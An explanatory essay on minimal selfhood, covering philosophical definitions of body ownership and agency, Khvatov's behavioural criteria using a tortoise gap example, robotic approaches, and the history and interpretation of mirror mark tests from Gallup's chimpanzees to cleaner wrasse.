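# Minimal selves in animals and robots: the tests and what they show

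## What a minimal self is and what a test for one must show

A minimal self is the most basic form of selfhood. A creature with a minimal self registers its body as its own and its actions as its own doing, and it can do so without language, a life story or any thought about itself. Philosophers use the idea to mark the least that being a self requires. Comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, look for minimal selves in animals, and since the late 1990s some engineers have tried to build versions of them into robots.

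These groups use the same term but agree much less on its definition. A reader who hears that an animal or robot "has a minimal self" learns little without also knowing what the speaker means by the phrase and what the animal or robot did that supports the claim.

### Body ownership and the sense of agency

Most current usage of the term comes from the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, who defined the minimal self in *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000) as "a consciousness of oneself as an immediate subject of experience, unextended in time". The last three words distinguish it from what he called the narrative self, which has a past and a future and consists of the stories people tell about themselves.

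Gallagher then divided the minimal self into two parts. The sense of agency is the sense that I am the one causing an action. The sense of ownership is the sense that I am the one undergoing an experience, for instance that the moving body is mine, whether or not I meant it to move. When you reach for a cup, you have both senses and don't notice that they are distinct. When a stranger pushes you from behind or a doctor lifts your arm during an examination, you sense that the moving body is yours but not that you are causing the movement.

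The reverse case is agency without ownership, as when you move a cursor with a mouse. You know you are moving the cursor, but you don't take it for part of your body. This example is less exact than the one with the doctor, because the hand on the mouse still feels like yours and your agency only extends beyond it to an effect in the world. Blanke and Metzinger (2009), in *Full-body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood*, describe a real loss of ownership over a limb. In somatoparaphrenia, which can follow damage to the right side of the brain, patients insist that their own hand belongs to someone else, often a doctor, a nurse or a friend.

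Gallagher's "ownership" covers any experience, including thoughts. Experimenters usually mean only body ownership, which is registering a body or body part as one's own. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* (Jahanian Najafabadi, Longo and Liepelt, 2026) uses the term this way and notes that the feeling of ownership accompanies both voluntary and involuntary movement.

The usual explanation of how a nervous system might do this starts from movement and needs four terms. Proprioception is the sensing of the position and movement of one's own body from within. Reafference is sensory input that one's own movement causes, such as the shift of the visual scene when the eyes turn, as opposed to input that the outside world causes. An efference copy is an internal copy of a motor command, which the nervous system uses to predict the command's sensory effects. A comparator is a mechanism that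 compares predicted with actual sensory input and treats a match as a sign of self-causation. When the nervous system commands the arm to reach, it uses a copy of the command to predict how the reach will look and feel. If the incoming signals match the prediction, the movement counts as self-made. A push from behind involves no such command, so there is no prediction for the resulting signals to match.

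Accounts differ on how the senses of agency and ownership arise. Gallagher's has two comparators. One checks the efference copy against the intention before the movement and produces the sense of agency, while the other uses sensory feedback to produce the sense of ownership. This would explain why some patients with schizophrenia feel their arm move but deny that they moved it, even when they intended that movement. More recent accounts place agency later in the process. In the account by Jahanian Najafabadi and colleagues, a match between prediction and feedback strengthens both agency and ownership. Scrambling an animal's feedback may therefore disturb either sense or both.

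None of this requires language. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner, 2019) describes a study of newborns by Philippe Rochat and a colleague that used the rooting reflex, which is triggered by a touch on the cheek. Infants rooted almost three times as often when the touch came from outside as when they touched themselves. They could tell the two apart by a simple cue, because touching their own cheek produces sensations in both the hand and the face. Whether detecting that cue is enough to count as having a self depends on the definition.

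### Rival meanings

There are several definitions of a minimal self. *Minimal self-consciousness and the flying man argument* acknowledges that a number of theorists have recently complained that the concept is not well defined. At *From being to identity*, a Royal Society discussion meeting on the self, the philosopher Dan Zahavi asked how minimal something can be and still be called a self.

His own answer sets a very low bar. Zahavi (2011), in *The experiential self*, presents a view, widespread in the phenomenological tradition, that ties a minimal notion of self to consciousness as such. Day and Zahavi (2026), in *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, define the minimal self as the subjectivity of experience. Every experience is had from a point of view and is present to whoever has it in a way that it is to nobody else. They call this "for-me-ness". It is not something added to the pain or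 colour experienced, and it requires no reflection. On this view, anything that has experiences has a minimal self, even without a sense of owning a body.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière sets a higher minimum: a sense of owning a body, being aware of it and, most basically, being located somewhere. The dispute is over reports from people who took the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT, some of whom write that body, place and self all vanished while awareness went on. Millière counts such episodes as selfless experience. Day and Zahavi, who analysed 411 of the reports, reply that the language is ambiguous, that the writers themselves call their descriptions inadequate, and that a radically thin self-consciousness may well have remained. They also admit that much of the dispute is verbal, since both sides can accept that for-me-ness survives and differ only over whether it should be called a "self". This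 seems right, and it means that no experiment on an animal could settle the matter.

Blanke and Metzinger, a neurologist and a philosopher, wanted the simplest form of the conscious experience of being someone, and called it minimal phenomenal selfhood. It has three components:

- identification with the body as a whole;
- location in space and time;
- a weak first-person perspective, by which they mean something purely geometrical, namely that the perceived scene has a point of origin.

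Blanke and Metzinger deliberately leave agency off the list. Out-of-body experiences and laboratory illusions can change where people feel they are and which body they identify with, and Blanke and Metzinger take this as evidence that agency only helps cause selfhood and isn't part of it. They allow that an artificial system that cannot move could have a real minimal self.

Blanke and Metzinger's insistence on the whole body matters for the evidence on animals. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible fake hand in time, and the fake begins to feel like the person's own. A follower of Gallagher can count this as a change in half of the minimal self, but for Blanke and Metzinger it changes ownership of a body part and leaves minimal phenomenal selfhood unchanged.

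Roboticists have mostly adopted Gallagher's two components but dropped his word "consciousness". Georgie and colleagues quote his definition in full and choose the minimal self partly because it is perhaps the aspect of consciousness most open to experiment, but they then face the question of how to measure a "subjective" experience in a robot. In *Building a robotic self*, Butz, Hafner and Lanillos (2026) set felt experience aside and describe a functional minimal self, meaning the mechanisms for answering "is this my body?" and "did I do it?" Gallagher had already remarked, in discussing an early robot by the engineer Jun Tani, that building a minimal self into a machine would mean dropping the requirement that the self be a conscious subject.

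Without that requirement, the standard for a minimal self can be much lower. *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics* (Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, 2024) cites a proposal by Gáspár Jékely and colleagues that sensitivity to reafference gives every bilaterian animal, from flatworms to people, an elementary sense of self.

The psychologist Ulric Neisser's 1988 division of self-knowledge into five kinds, each with its own sources of information, helps to sort these meanings. The ecological self is the self perceived directly as a body acting in its surroundings. The interpersonal self appears in face-to-face exchange with others. The extended self rests on memory and anticipation, and the private self on the discovery that nobody else has one's experiences. The conceptual self is the set of one's beliefs about oneself. Prescott and colleagues say that ownership plus agency largely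 coincides with the ecological self, and Gallagher equates the narrative self with the extended one. Minimal phenomenal selfhood is also closest to the ecological self, but it requires that the subject consciously experience it. Zahavi's for-me-ness has no obvious place on the list. It differs even from the private self, which it superficially resembles, because the private self depends on a discovery and for-me-ness is supposed to be there before any discovery.

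### What behaviour can reach

Of these meanings, a behavioural test can establish only the functional one. When an animal picks the gap that fits its body, the choice can show that information about its body helped control its behaviour, but not that the animal felt anything, because the same information could steer the same choice without any feeling. *Aidification of the self* points out that an outside observer cannot tell whether Alter3, a robot whose reactions had suggested a rubber-hand effect, has any inner awareness of starting its own movements. The same difficulty applies to animals, though their kinship with us may give other grounds for an opinion.

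Psychologists often measure the rubber-hand illusion by proprioceptive drift, which is how far the felt position of a person's hidden hand shifts towards the fake one. Jahanian Najafabadi and colleagues report that drift may occur even in people who do not consciously experience the illusion of ownership, though human subjects can at least tell researchers when they don't feel it.

Even tests that set feeling aside need construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the capacity it is said to measure. An animal may pass such a test out of habit or because it likes big holes, in which case the test has measured the habit or the preference instead of the capacity.

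### Three levels of self-representation

The most detailed recent attempt to deal with this is *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation* by Ivan Khvatov (2026), a psychologist in Moscow. He uses "self-representation" only for cases where facts about an organism's own body or actions work as variables in regulating what it does. Within these cases he distinguishes three levels, and he warns against reading them as an evolutionary ladder.

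Implicit bodily self-representation is the organisation of posture, movement and bodily boundaries that lets an animal walk, turn and avoid obstacles. Minimal self-related awareness begins when the animal, before it acts, relates its own body or action to a constraint in the environment as a condition of what could happen next. Reflective self-representation makes the self an object of thought, description and evaluation. Khvatov finds it fully developed only in humans and expects at most precursors in other species.

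Ordinary body-scaled movement belongs to the implicit level. A cat that trots through a half-open door without touching the frame has moved in a way that suits its width. It may have gone through that door many times before, or it may be using its sight and whiskers to correct its course as it moves. It may also simply perceive the door as passable. Psychologists call this kind of possibility for action, which depends on both the environment and the animal's body, an affordance. Any of these would explain the smooth passage, and none requires the cat to represent its width separately and compare it with the gap. Khvatov argues that an observer can hardly tell the implicit level apart from good motor control, though he does not deny that it is a form of self-representation.

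The word "awareness" in the name of the middle level can mislead, because Khvatov defines that level by what an observer can detect in behaviour, which puts it under the functional reading. The level also requires planning around one's own body, which neither Gallagher nor Prescott and colleagues require, so an animal could fail every test of minimal self-related awareness and still have a minimal self in their sense.

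### Two gaps and six conditions

Khvatov lists six conditions that together justify inferring minimal self-related awareness. A hypothetical experiment shows what each one adds. Suppose a board with two gaps stands between a tortoise, whose rigid shell can't squeeze through a narrow space, and a dish of food. One gap, on the shorter route to the food, is a slit 15 centimetres wide and 60 high. The other is a 25-centimetre square. An adult with a shell 20 centimetres wide fits only through the square, while a juvenile half as wide fits through either.

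The experimenter must first be able to identify and vary the bodily fact at issue. Here that fact is the width of the shell, which can be varied by testing both adults and juveniles. But adults are also older and have bumped into more things. A better method would be to strap a light frame to a juvenile to make it 20 centimetres wide, which changes its width without changing its age or experience.

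Next, the choice has to depend on how the animal's width relates to the gap. If juveniles take the quick route through the slit while adults go round to the square on the same board, the board alone cannot explain the difference. Khvatov bases his main distinction on this dependence. On what he calls a weak affordance account, the animal treats a gap as passable, but nobody has shown that its own size affected its choice. In self-representational evaluation, the choice changes when the relation between body and gap changes.

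Timing also matters. To show anticipation, an adult must turn away from the slit before contact. If it wedges its shell in the slit, backs out and then tries the square, it is reacting to the collision.

Khvatov also looks for signs that the animal gathers information before it commits to a choice. He separates epistemic actions, which find something out, from pragmatic ones, which carry out a choice. The tortoise might walk up to both gaps, stop, put its head into the slit, and only then push, with its first push at the square. He regards this pattern of inspecting widely and committing selectively as particularly informative. It strengthens the case but isn't strictly necessary, since a tortoise that walked straight through the correct gap wouldn't deserve a lower score for being quick.

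The behaviour should then carry over to new situations, such as round holes, low arches, gaps in other places, and the juvenile in its frame. Early trials give the strongest evidence, because the animal has not had time to learn which hole leads to food. If a juvenile has had a chance to walk about in the frame and then refuses the slit at the first opportunity, a rule about slits could not easily explain the refusal.

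The last condition is that the test controls for simpler explanations. Khvatov names about a dozen. Several apply to the tortoise, and each has a remedy.

| Simpler explanation | How it could yield the right choice | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for large openings | The larger gap is often also the passable one | Give the slit the larger area (900 square centimetres against 625), so that the rule sends adults the wrong way |
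| Side bias | The animal always turns left, and the passable gap is on the left | Swap the gaps between trials |
| Reward history | Square holes have led to food before | Score first trials on unfamiliar shapes |
| Correction after failure | The animal bumps into one gap and tries the other | Count only first attempts, and refusals before contact |
| Scent | Earlier animals left a trail through the gap that they used | Replace the board between animals |
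| Cues from people | The experimenter glances at the right gap | Keep people out of sight |

Khvatov grades the evidence as strong when animals' early choices scale with each individual's body and transfer to new layouts. It is only suggestive when animals tell passable gaps from impassable ones in a test with few controls, and weak when one of the simpler explanations accounts for all the results, however impressive the animal looked.

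Affordances are by definition relative to the perceiver's body, as Khvatov himself acknowledges. A follower of James Gibson, the psychologist who introduced them, could therefore still object that a tortoise well tuned to its surroundings might see the slit as "too narrow" without representing its own width at all. The second condition alone does not rule this out. The frame makes the objection harder to sustain, because the old tuning would now give the wrong answer and the tortoise would have to take account of a change in itself. Even then, a Gibsonian could say that the tortoise had retuned quickly while walking about. The six conditions can show that the animal's own width affected its choice before it committed itself, but not the form in which its nervous system carries that width.

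They also suit some capacities better than others. Khvatov judges that body size and body weight currently give the clearest cases, and he urges more caution about agency, which is half of the minimal self on Gallagher's account. Researchers can easily measure a shell and a gap, but it is harder to isolate whether an animal registers an event as its own doing, since an animal that presses a lever merely because pressing has been rewarded will look much the same. Khvatov also limits what he infers from a single result. If an animal passes the mark test by using a mirror to find a mark on its own body, that is evidence that it represents its visible appearance. An animal that fails may still know how wide it is.

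## Mirror tests in animals

The best-known test of whether animals recognise themselves is the mark test, in which an animal has to use a mirror to find a mark on a part of its body it cannot see directly. The American psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the test in *Chimpanzees* (1970), a report in *Science*. According to *Wild recognition* (2025), the clinical child psychologist Beulah Amsterdam independently devised it for infants.

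Researchers have since put mirrors in front of elephants, magpies, mice and a small reef fish. They disagree about which of these animals passed, and about whether passing requires a concept of oneself or only the ability to notice that the reflection moves when one does.

### Gallup's chimpanzees

Many animals treat their reflection as another member of their species. Gallup suspected that they might need more practice, since people in his culture live with mirrors all their lives. *Simian Selves* (2026) recounts that he kept each of four wild-born chimpanzees for ten days in a small cage in an otherwise empty room with a full-length mirror.

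*Self-Recognition in Primates* (Gallup, 1977) reports that the chimpanzees at first bobbed, called and made threats at the mirror, as they would at a stranger. After two or three days this behaviour faded, and they began to use the mirror as they groomed parts of the body they could not see directly, picked food from between their teeth, blew bubbles and made faces.

Gallup was convinced that the chimpanzees recognised themselves, but he doubted that other scientists would accept this interpretation of chimpanzees making faces. So after the tenth day he took the mirror away, anaesthetised each animal and painted a bright red dye on the top of one eyebrow ridge and the upper half of the opposite ear. When the chimpanzees woke, he counted how often they touched the marked skin without a mirror, then brought the mirror back and counted again. Touches rose more than 25-fold. "It didn't require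 any statistics," Gallup recalled in Nautilus' *What do animals see in a mirror*. The chimpanzees also spent more time looking at the mirror, and some inspected or sniffed the fingers that had touched the marks, although the dye had already dried.

The procedure rules out several simpler explanations. The chimpanzees were unconscious when Gallup painted them, so they could not have known he had done it. He had tried the dye on his own skin beforehand and could neither feel nor smell it. The count without the mirror showed how often the animals touched those spots anyway, from habit or an itch. Gallup also anaesthetised and marked several chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They treated the reflection as a stranger and never touched the marks, so seeing a chimpanzee with a red brow is not enough to make a chimpanzee touch its own. Gallup concluded that the others had learned to recognise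 themselves during the ten days.

The order of the two counts allows another explanation, however. In the standard method, the experimenter counts touches first without the mirror and then with it (Heyes 1995). Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist and the most persistent critic of the ape evidence, argued that the animals had longer to recover from the anaesthetic before the second count and might have touched their faces more even without a mirror. The chimpanzees without mirror experience are evidence against this, since they had also been under anaesthetic and left the marks alone, but there were too few of them to settle the question.

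Gallup ran the same procedure on rhesus monkeys, Java monkeys and stump-tailed macaques. After as long as 21 days with a mirror, none had used it to examine itself, and none responded to the dye. He later gave a single crab-eating macaque more than 2,400 hours of mirror exposure over five months, with no better result. Monkeys that see food or a person reflected in a mirror can learn to turn away from it and go to the real thing. But they seemed unable to recognize their own reflection, and Gallup interpreted this as a real difference between the great apes and other primates.

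### Later passes and failures

Orangutans passed the mirror test soon after chimpanzees, and bonobos passed later, but the four gorillas in Suarez and Gallup's *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas* (1981) failed. They had a mirror for five hours a day over 16 days. The experimenters marked the gorillas' faces and also their wrists, where the animals could see the marks without a mirror. The gorillas took an interest in the wrist marks but never touched the face marks, so indifference to marks could not explain the failure.

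Other gorillas have passed. *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* (2022) reviews 21 studies of one to six animals each. Fifteen used a mark test, and in one of these, by Jürgen Lethmate, two of four marked gorillas passed. The most famous gorilla to pass is Koko, who grew up among people. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary's *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (2025) repeats a proposed explanation: gorillas normally avoid looking each other in the face, and Koko had never picked up that habit.

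Even in the species with the best record, many individuals fail. About 75 per cent of young adult chimpanzees pass, but far fewer younger or ageing ones do. Kohda and colleagues put the rate for great apes, elephants and magpies at 30 to 40 per cent, and *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* (2025) gives a quarter to a third for nonhuman animals generally. Researchers still tend to report the result as a fact about the species. *Conscious birds* (2025) describes how they label a whole species "self-aware" when an animal reaches for its mark.

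The samples in these tests are very small. For elephants, the positive evidence comes from a 2006 experiment by Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss. They gave three Asian elephants a very large mirror, then put a visible mark and an invisible sham mark on each elephant's head. The sham mark tested whether the elephants were reacting to the feel of the paint. One elephant touched the visible mark.

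The mirror-test evidence for dolphins comes from two captive males, which Reiss and Lori Marino tested in 2001. A dolphin cannot touch its own head, so the experimenters counted it as passing if it hurried to the mirror after marking, circled its head and held the marked area up for a close look. This is a reasonable substitute for touching the mark, but it leaves more to the observer's judgement.

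In *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, Reiss (2026) recently added another whale species to the list, based on a similar number of animals. Four belugas at the New York Aquarium saw a mirror and, as a control, a transparent panel. Two of them, a mother and her daughter, behaved at the mirror as if examining themselves, and both then took the mark test. The mother passed one of the initial tests in a series. A single pass in a series is weak evidence by itself, so the case for belugas rests more on what the two whales did before they were marked.

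The bird results have held up less well. In 2008 Helmut Prior and colleagues put small stickers on the throats of five magpies, below the birds' line of sight. Magpies with coloured stickers scratched at them in front of the mirror, but they did not do this with black stickers, which were invisible against their black feathers. This was the first time an animal other than a mammal had passed the test. In 2020 a team led by Manuel Soler closely repeated the experiment with more magpies and did not get the same result. The team urged caution about the original finding but did not claim to have disproved it.

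House crows have also given conflicting results. Four of six birds reacted to their marks in a 2019 experiment, but *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* (2021) failed to repeat this with five birds. The 2021 paper suggests that some of the earlier "mark-directed" behaviour may have been ordinary preening, since one of the successful crows had also preened a great deal at the mirror with no mark on it. *No evidence for self-recognition in a small passerine, the great tit* (Kraft, Forštová and colleagues, 2017) found no sign of the ability in great tits, although they are good problem-solvers.

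Mice come close to passing the mirror test. Jun Yokose and colleagues reported in 2023 that black mice with white ink on their foreheads groomed their heads more in front of a mirror. The effect disappeared if the ink was black, so the mice needed to see the mark. It also required a large patch of ink, so they probably needed to feel the mark too. Gallup chose his dye so that his chimpanzees could not feel it.

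### The cleaner wrasse

The most disputed pass of the mirror test is by the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish a few centimetres long that eats parasites off larger fish. Masanori Kohda of Osaka Metropolitan University and his colleagues first reported it in 2019. They injected a dot of brown elastomer, a soft plastic, under the skin of the throat. A wrasse can't touch its throat directly, but it can scrape it against a rock, as fish do when something irritates them. The marked fish swam up to the mirror, where they could see the dot, and then scraped their throats. They didn't scrape when there was no mirror or when the dot was transparent.

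Many people, including Gallup, found this hard to believe. In 2020 he and the psychologist James Anderson argued that conclusive evidence of self-recognition in animals still existed only for chimpanzees and, to some degree, orangutans. They thought that the other studies lacked necessary controls and that some form of associative learning might explain the fish's behavior. Gallup also pointed out that a cleaner wrasse feeds on parasites it finds on other fish, so a brown dot would be sure to attract its attention, and it might mistake the dot for a parasite on another fish.

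Kohda's group replied with more fish and new controls. In two later papers, 37 of 38 wrasse with brown marks scraped their throats. The team then injected ten fish with the same amount of the same plastic in the same place, but coloured blue or green, and none scraped. This is good evidence that the injection alone doesn't make the fish scrape, because a green lump should itch as much as a brown one. The fish evidently care about the dot because it looks like a parasite, which confirms half of Gallup's point.

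The other half is harder to defend. A wrasse that saw a parasite on another fish should try to eat the parasite, but these wrasse went away and scraped their own throats. A sceptic could still say that seeing a parasite on any wrasse makes a wrasse scrape itself, much as watching someone scratch makes people itch.

In experiments published in 2023, wrasse that had passed the mark test saw still photographs. They attacked photographs of unfamiliar wrasse but not of themselves. They also attacked composites showing a stranger's face on their own body, but not those showing their own face on a stranger's body. Unmarked fish then saw pictures with a brown dot painted on the throat. They scraped their own throats if the picture was of themselves, but not if it was of a stranger, and only if they had previously lived with a mirror.

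The lack of aggression alone proves little. After days in front of a mirror, a wrasse's own face is familiar to it, and the fish may simply stop attacking what it takes to be a harmless neighbour. The throat-scraping, the strongest result in the series, is much harder to explain this way. Familiarity with a face gives a fish no reason to look for the parasite on its own body, and the fish cannot have been matching its movements to the photograph's, because a photograph does not move.

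The group also tested whether wrasse learn their own size from mirrors. In 2024 Taiga Kobayashi and colleagues showed the fish photographs of wrasse 10 per cent larger and 10 per cent smaller than themselves. The fish attacked both before they had seen a mirror, but afterwards they stopped challenging the larger ones. This change at least resembles the evidence Khvatov asks for, because the choice came to depend on how the opponent compared with the fish's own body. But a fish could also compare the photograph with the fish it remembered from the mirror, without taking that fish to be itself.

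In the latest experiment, reported in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual order by marking nine wrasse before they had ever seen a mirror. They uncovered a mirror the next morning. Seven of the fish attacked it and then kept their distance. All nine went on to what the researchers call contingency testing, in which they swam up to the reflection, leaned or lined up with it and watched it, sometimes while swimming away. Six scraped their throats within two hours, some after only about half an hour.

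Sogawa and colleagues conclude that the fish must have been self-aware before they met a mirror, since associative learning could not work so quickly. This doesn't follow, because a fish may need to discover only that the image copies its movements, and the contingency testing lasted between about four minutes and more than two hours. They also date self-recognition to the first scrape and reinterpret everything the fish did afterwards accordingly, which assumes that the scrape shows self-recognition.

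According to Discover Magazine's *Like Dolphins, This Tiny Reef Fish Sees and May Be Experimenting*, the researchers apparently think the fish may already have sensed something odd on their bodies, which the mirror then confirmed. If so, the wrasse had a tactile clue, as the mice did. The blue and green marks show that this clue is not enough to cause scraping, but it may still contribute.

On the third and fourth days, three of the fish also unexpectedly carried bits of shrimp up from the bottom, dropped them beside the mirror and followed them down, touching the glass with their mouths. Sogawa and colleagues compare this to dolphins blowing bubbles in front of mirrors and suggest that the wrasse were finding out how the mirror works.

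### Passes that people have trained

If an animal can be taught to pass the mirror test, passing may not be a sign of a self-concept. In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner tried to show this with three pigeons. They rewarded the birds with food for pecking at dots on their own feathers, with no mirror present. Separately, they rewarded them for using a mirror to find a target out of direct view, then turning to peck it. Finally, they stuck a dot low on each pigeon's breast and fitted a bib that hid it from the bird. The pigeons ignored the dot when there was no mirror, but when there was one they looked at the reflection and tried to peck at the place on their own bodies, although nobody had trained them to combine the two habits.

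Epstein and Koerner (1986), in *Self Concept and Other Daemons*, concluded that "self-concept" is an explanatory fiction. In their view, psychologists observe a behaviour, invent something inside the animal to explain it, and stop looking for the real causes in the animal's anatomy and history.

Rhesus monkeys needed a different kind of training. In 2015 Liangtang Chang and colleagues seated monkeys in front of a mirror and shone a mildly irritating laser on their faces, so that the monkeys felt a spot and saw it in the mirror at once. After two to five weeks, the monkeys would touch a spot that they could see but not feel. In their home cages, five of the seven trained monkeys touched marks on their faces at the mirror and also used it to look at parts of their bodies that they normally couldn't see. Four monkeys that had lived with mirrors but had no such training did neither. In 2017 the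 same group trained monkeys to reach for lights visible only in a mirror, which taught them to connect what they saw with the felt position of their arms. Monkeys trained this way also passed the mark test.

Anderson and Gallup (2015), in *Mirror self-recognition*, reviewed attempts to "promote and engineer" self-recognition and did not accept the results as genuine. Their doubt is understandable, because the mark test is convincing only when nobody has rewarded the animal for touching the mark. A pigeon rewarded for pecking dots on itself would be expected to peck a dot whether or not it recognizes itself.

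The monkeys are a better case than the pigeons, though, because they went beyond their training and inspected their hindquarters, which nobody had rewarded them for doing. They seem to have lacked a link between where they saw something and where they would feel it, and once they had the link they found uses for it. Gallup's chimpanzees also needed days in front of a mirror before they passed, so needing experience doesn't in itself disqualify a pass. The pigeons do show that an animal can touch the mark by combining two separately learned habits. Whether a given animal did so depends on what it had learned beforehand, and there is no sign that the chimpanzees had learned such habits.

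Some monkeys may recognize themselves in mirrors without training. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* (Rajala, Reininger and colleagues, 2010) reports that rhesus monkeys with surgical head implants used mirrors to look at the implants and at their genitals, though they failed the standard mark test. Christopher Coe, a primate researcher not involved in the study, told The Scientist in *Are monkeys self-aware?* that it showed rhesus monkeys can acquire the ability "in the right setting and with the right tools".

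### What a pass might mean

Gallup read his result as evidence of a concept of self. He reasoned that an animal can recognise itself only if it has some identity to recognise. He later proposed that animals that pass can also think about their own past and future, attribute mental states to others and even reflect on death. Few later critics accept all of these claims, and none of the mirror experiments tests them.

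The main rival account, which the psychologist Robert Mitchell called kinaesthetic-visual matching, requires much less of the animal. An animal feels its arm go up and sees an arm go up in the mirror. After enough of these coincidences, it can treat the image as a guide to its own body and use it to find a mark on its brow. Heyes similarly argued that the animal has to distinguish sensations caused by its own body from others, which it already has to do to avoid bumping into things. This is the comparison of expected with actual feedback described in the previous section, applied to feedback from a mirror. If this account is right, an animal that passes the test needs body ownership, some sensitivity to its own agency and skill at using mirrors.

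An experiment by Kitchen, Denton and Brent fits this account fairly well. They gave six female chimpanzees mirrors that distorted or multiplied their reflections, and the chimpanzees still used the mirrors to examine themselves. The reflections looked wrong, but they still moved in time with the chimpanzees. The experimenters went further and concluded that the chimpanzees must have been capable of abstraction to recognize themselves despite the distortion.

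The wrasse photographs are the main evidence on the other side. Kohda and colleagues argue that a fish that recognises a still picture of itself must have a mental image of its own face, and therefore has private self-awareness. The term comes from the psychologist Alain Morin, who distinguishes public self-awareness, which concerns visible things such as appearance and behaviour, from private self-awareness, which concerns things others cannot observe, such as emotions and goals. It is plausible that the fish has a mental image of its face, but this doesn't show private self-awareness, because a face is visible to others. A wrasse that remembers what it looks like is doing more than matching movements in the moment, but it may know nothing about its own moods. Morin himself thinks private self-awareness requires speech.

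De Waal, who helped to test the elephants, objected to dividing animals into those that pass and those that fail, and proposed a gradual scale instead. Some animals never stop treating their reflection as a stranger. Others fail the mark test but seem to find their reflection odd and don't react to it as they would to a real stranger. Further along are animals that can use a mirror to find food, then those that pass only if they can also feel the mark, and finally those that pass by sight alone. The scale can accommodate nearly every result in this section, but Kohda and colleagues complain that it gives no ecological reason why a species should end up where it does. Brain size doesn't explain it either, since the wrasse passed.

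Kohda and colleagues also reject the lower steps of the scale. They think an animal that can use a mirror as a tool has probably already recognised itself and just doesn't care about the mark. Pigs, sea lions, parrots and jays can use mirrors this way, and Bradford (2026), in *Crabs can’t hide from an octopus with a mirror*, reports that octopuses can work out where an item is from its reflection alone. If Kohda and colleagues are right, all of these animals may recognise themselves, and self-awareness may go back to a common ancestor of fish and mammals.

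That is a large claim to base on mirror use. To find a crab it sees in a mirror, an animal has to learn how places in the mirror correspond to places in the tank, but it doesn't have to work out which animal in the mirror is itself. Kohda and colleagues concede this in the case of marmosets that could use a mirror to get hidden food. When these marmosets saw a dab of chocolate cream on their own heads, they tried to eat it off the glass.

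Researchers can check what else human infants can do when they start to pass the mirror test, which might help in interpreting a pass. In Western countries, about half of infants pass by 18 months and almost all by 24 months. But Bard, Todd and colleagues warn in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants* that developmental psychologists use a different method and different assumptions from Gallup's, so a pass does not necessarily mean the same thing in an infant as in a chimpanzee.

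In *How does the developing mind construct a self?*, Southgate (2026) gathers evidence that something important changes at about this age. Children who pass the mirror test are more likely to use personal pronouns and to show embarrassment and empathy. In her group's experiments, 18-month-olds who passed were better at encoding objects assigned to themselves, while those who failed favoured objects assigned to somebody else. The two groups did not differ on other measures of general development.

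Victoria Southgate, a developmental psychologist, has proposed a mechanism for the change. In her account, a heartbeat is so constant that the brain predicts it completely and the infant doesn't notice it. When a parent looks straight into the infant's eyes, the infant's heart speeds up or slows down, and the infant can become aware of this unexpected change. The brain's response to each heartbeat marks the change in heart rate as belonging to the infant's own body. With repetition, being looked at becomes linked to this bodily feeling.

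The second ingredient is the expectation that other people's looks are directed at something. By the end of their first year, infants understand this and search for the target. When someone looks at the infant, the infant expects a target but has nothing to fill that role. Southgate suggests that the infant fills it with the feeling that already accompanies being looked at. The result would be a first, basic concept of self as the thing other people are looking at, to which memories, preferences and roles can later attach.

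No experiment has yet tested the whole chain, though some evidence fits it. Infants in several non-Western societies, including communities in Vanuatu and Congo, pass the mirror test later, and researchers have separately found differences in how much eye contact these infants experience. In one study, mutual eye contact at three months predicted passing at 18 to 20 months. But parents who gaze at their babies a lot probably differ from other parents in other ways too, and families differ in how often they show a baby a mirror.

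In Southgate's account, a bodily feeling comes first, and she says it is close to the minimal, pre-reflective self that Zahavi describes. Concepts come later, and she links passing the mirror test to them. If she is right about children, a one-year-old who fails the test can still have a minimal self, because the test requires more than that. If Mitchell and Heyes are right about animals, an animal may need little more than a minimal self and good eyesight to pass. Both accounts could be true, because a child and a fish might produce the same behaviour through different processes. Southgate thinks that probably few species besides humans, if any, have a concept of self.

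None of these accounts implies that the mark test measures consciousness. *Through the looking glass* (2022), a study of marked dolphins, points out that carrion crows fail the test even though they show the same behavioural and neural signs of conscious perception as people.

### Why failure is weak evidence

In rural Kenya, researchers gave the mirror test to 82 children, and only two passed. The other 80 barely reacted to the mark, but this doesn't show that they had no sense of self. They may have had little experience of mirrors, or may have felt it wasn't their place to touch an odd mark in front of a visiting adult. There are at least as many possible reasons for an animal to fail.

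The first standard criticism Khvatov lists is that the mirror test is visual, while many species depend more on smell, touch, whiskers or the movement of water. Dogs take little interest in mirrors but a lot in odours, and they pass a smell-based version of the test.

The animal also has to be able to act on the mark. In 1977 Gallup thought that porpoises might well be capable of self-recognition because of their large and complex brains, but he couldn't see how to devise an objective test for an animal with flippers instead of arms. Wrasse can scrape the mark on rocks. If an animal can't do anything similar, an experimenter has to interpret how it holds its body, as Reiss and Marino did with their dolphins.

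Motivation is probably the biggest difficulty. If Kohda's group had started with green marks, they would have recorded a complete failure and might have stopped there. Two of Plotnik's three elephants left their marks alone, and he and his colleagues suggested that a smudge may not matter much to an elephant. One group of researchers addressed this problem by first asking children to help clean a spot off a doll's face, which taught them that a spot was something to remove. More of the children then passed. Suarez and Gallup addressed it by marking gorillas' wrists, where the animals could see the marks directly. If an animal reaches for a mark it can see directly but ignores the one in the mirror, its failure is stronger evidence that it does not recognize itself.

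Fear and social habits can also interfere with the test. Rhesus monkeys, like gorillas, avoid direct eye contact, and an animal that does this won't study its reflection long enough to recognize it as its own. Some animals attack the reflection and never get past that stage.

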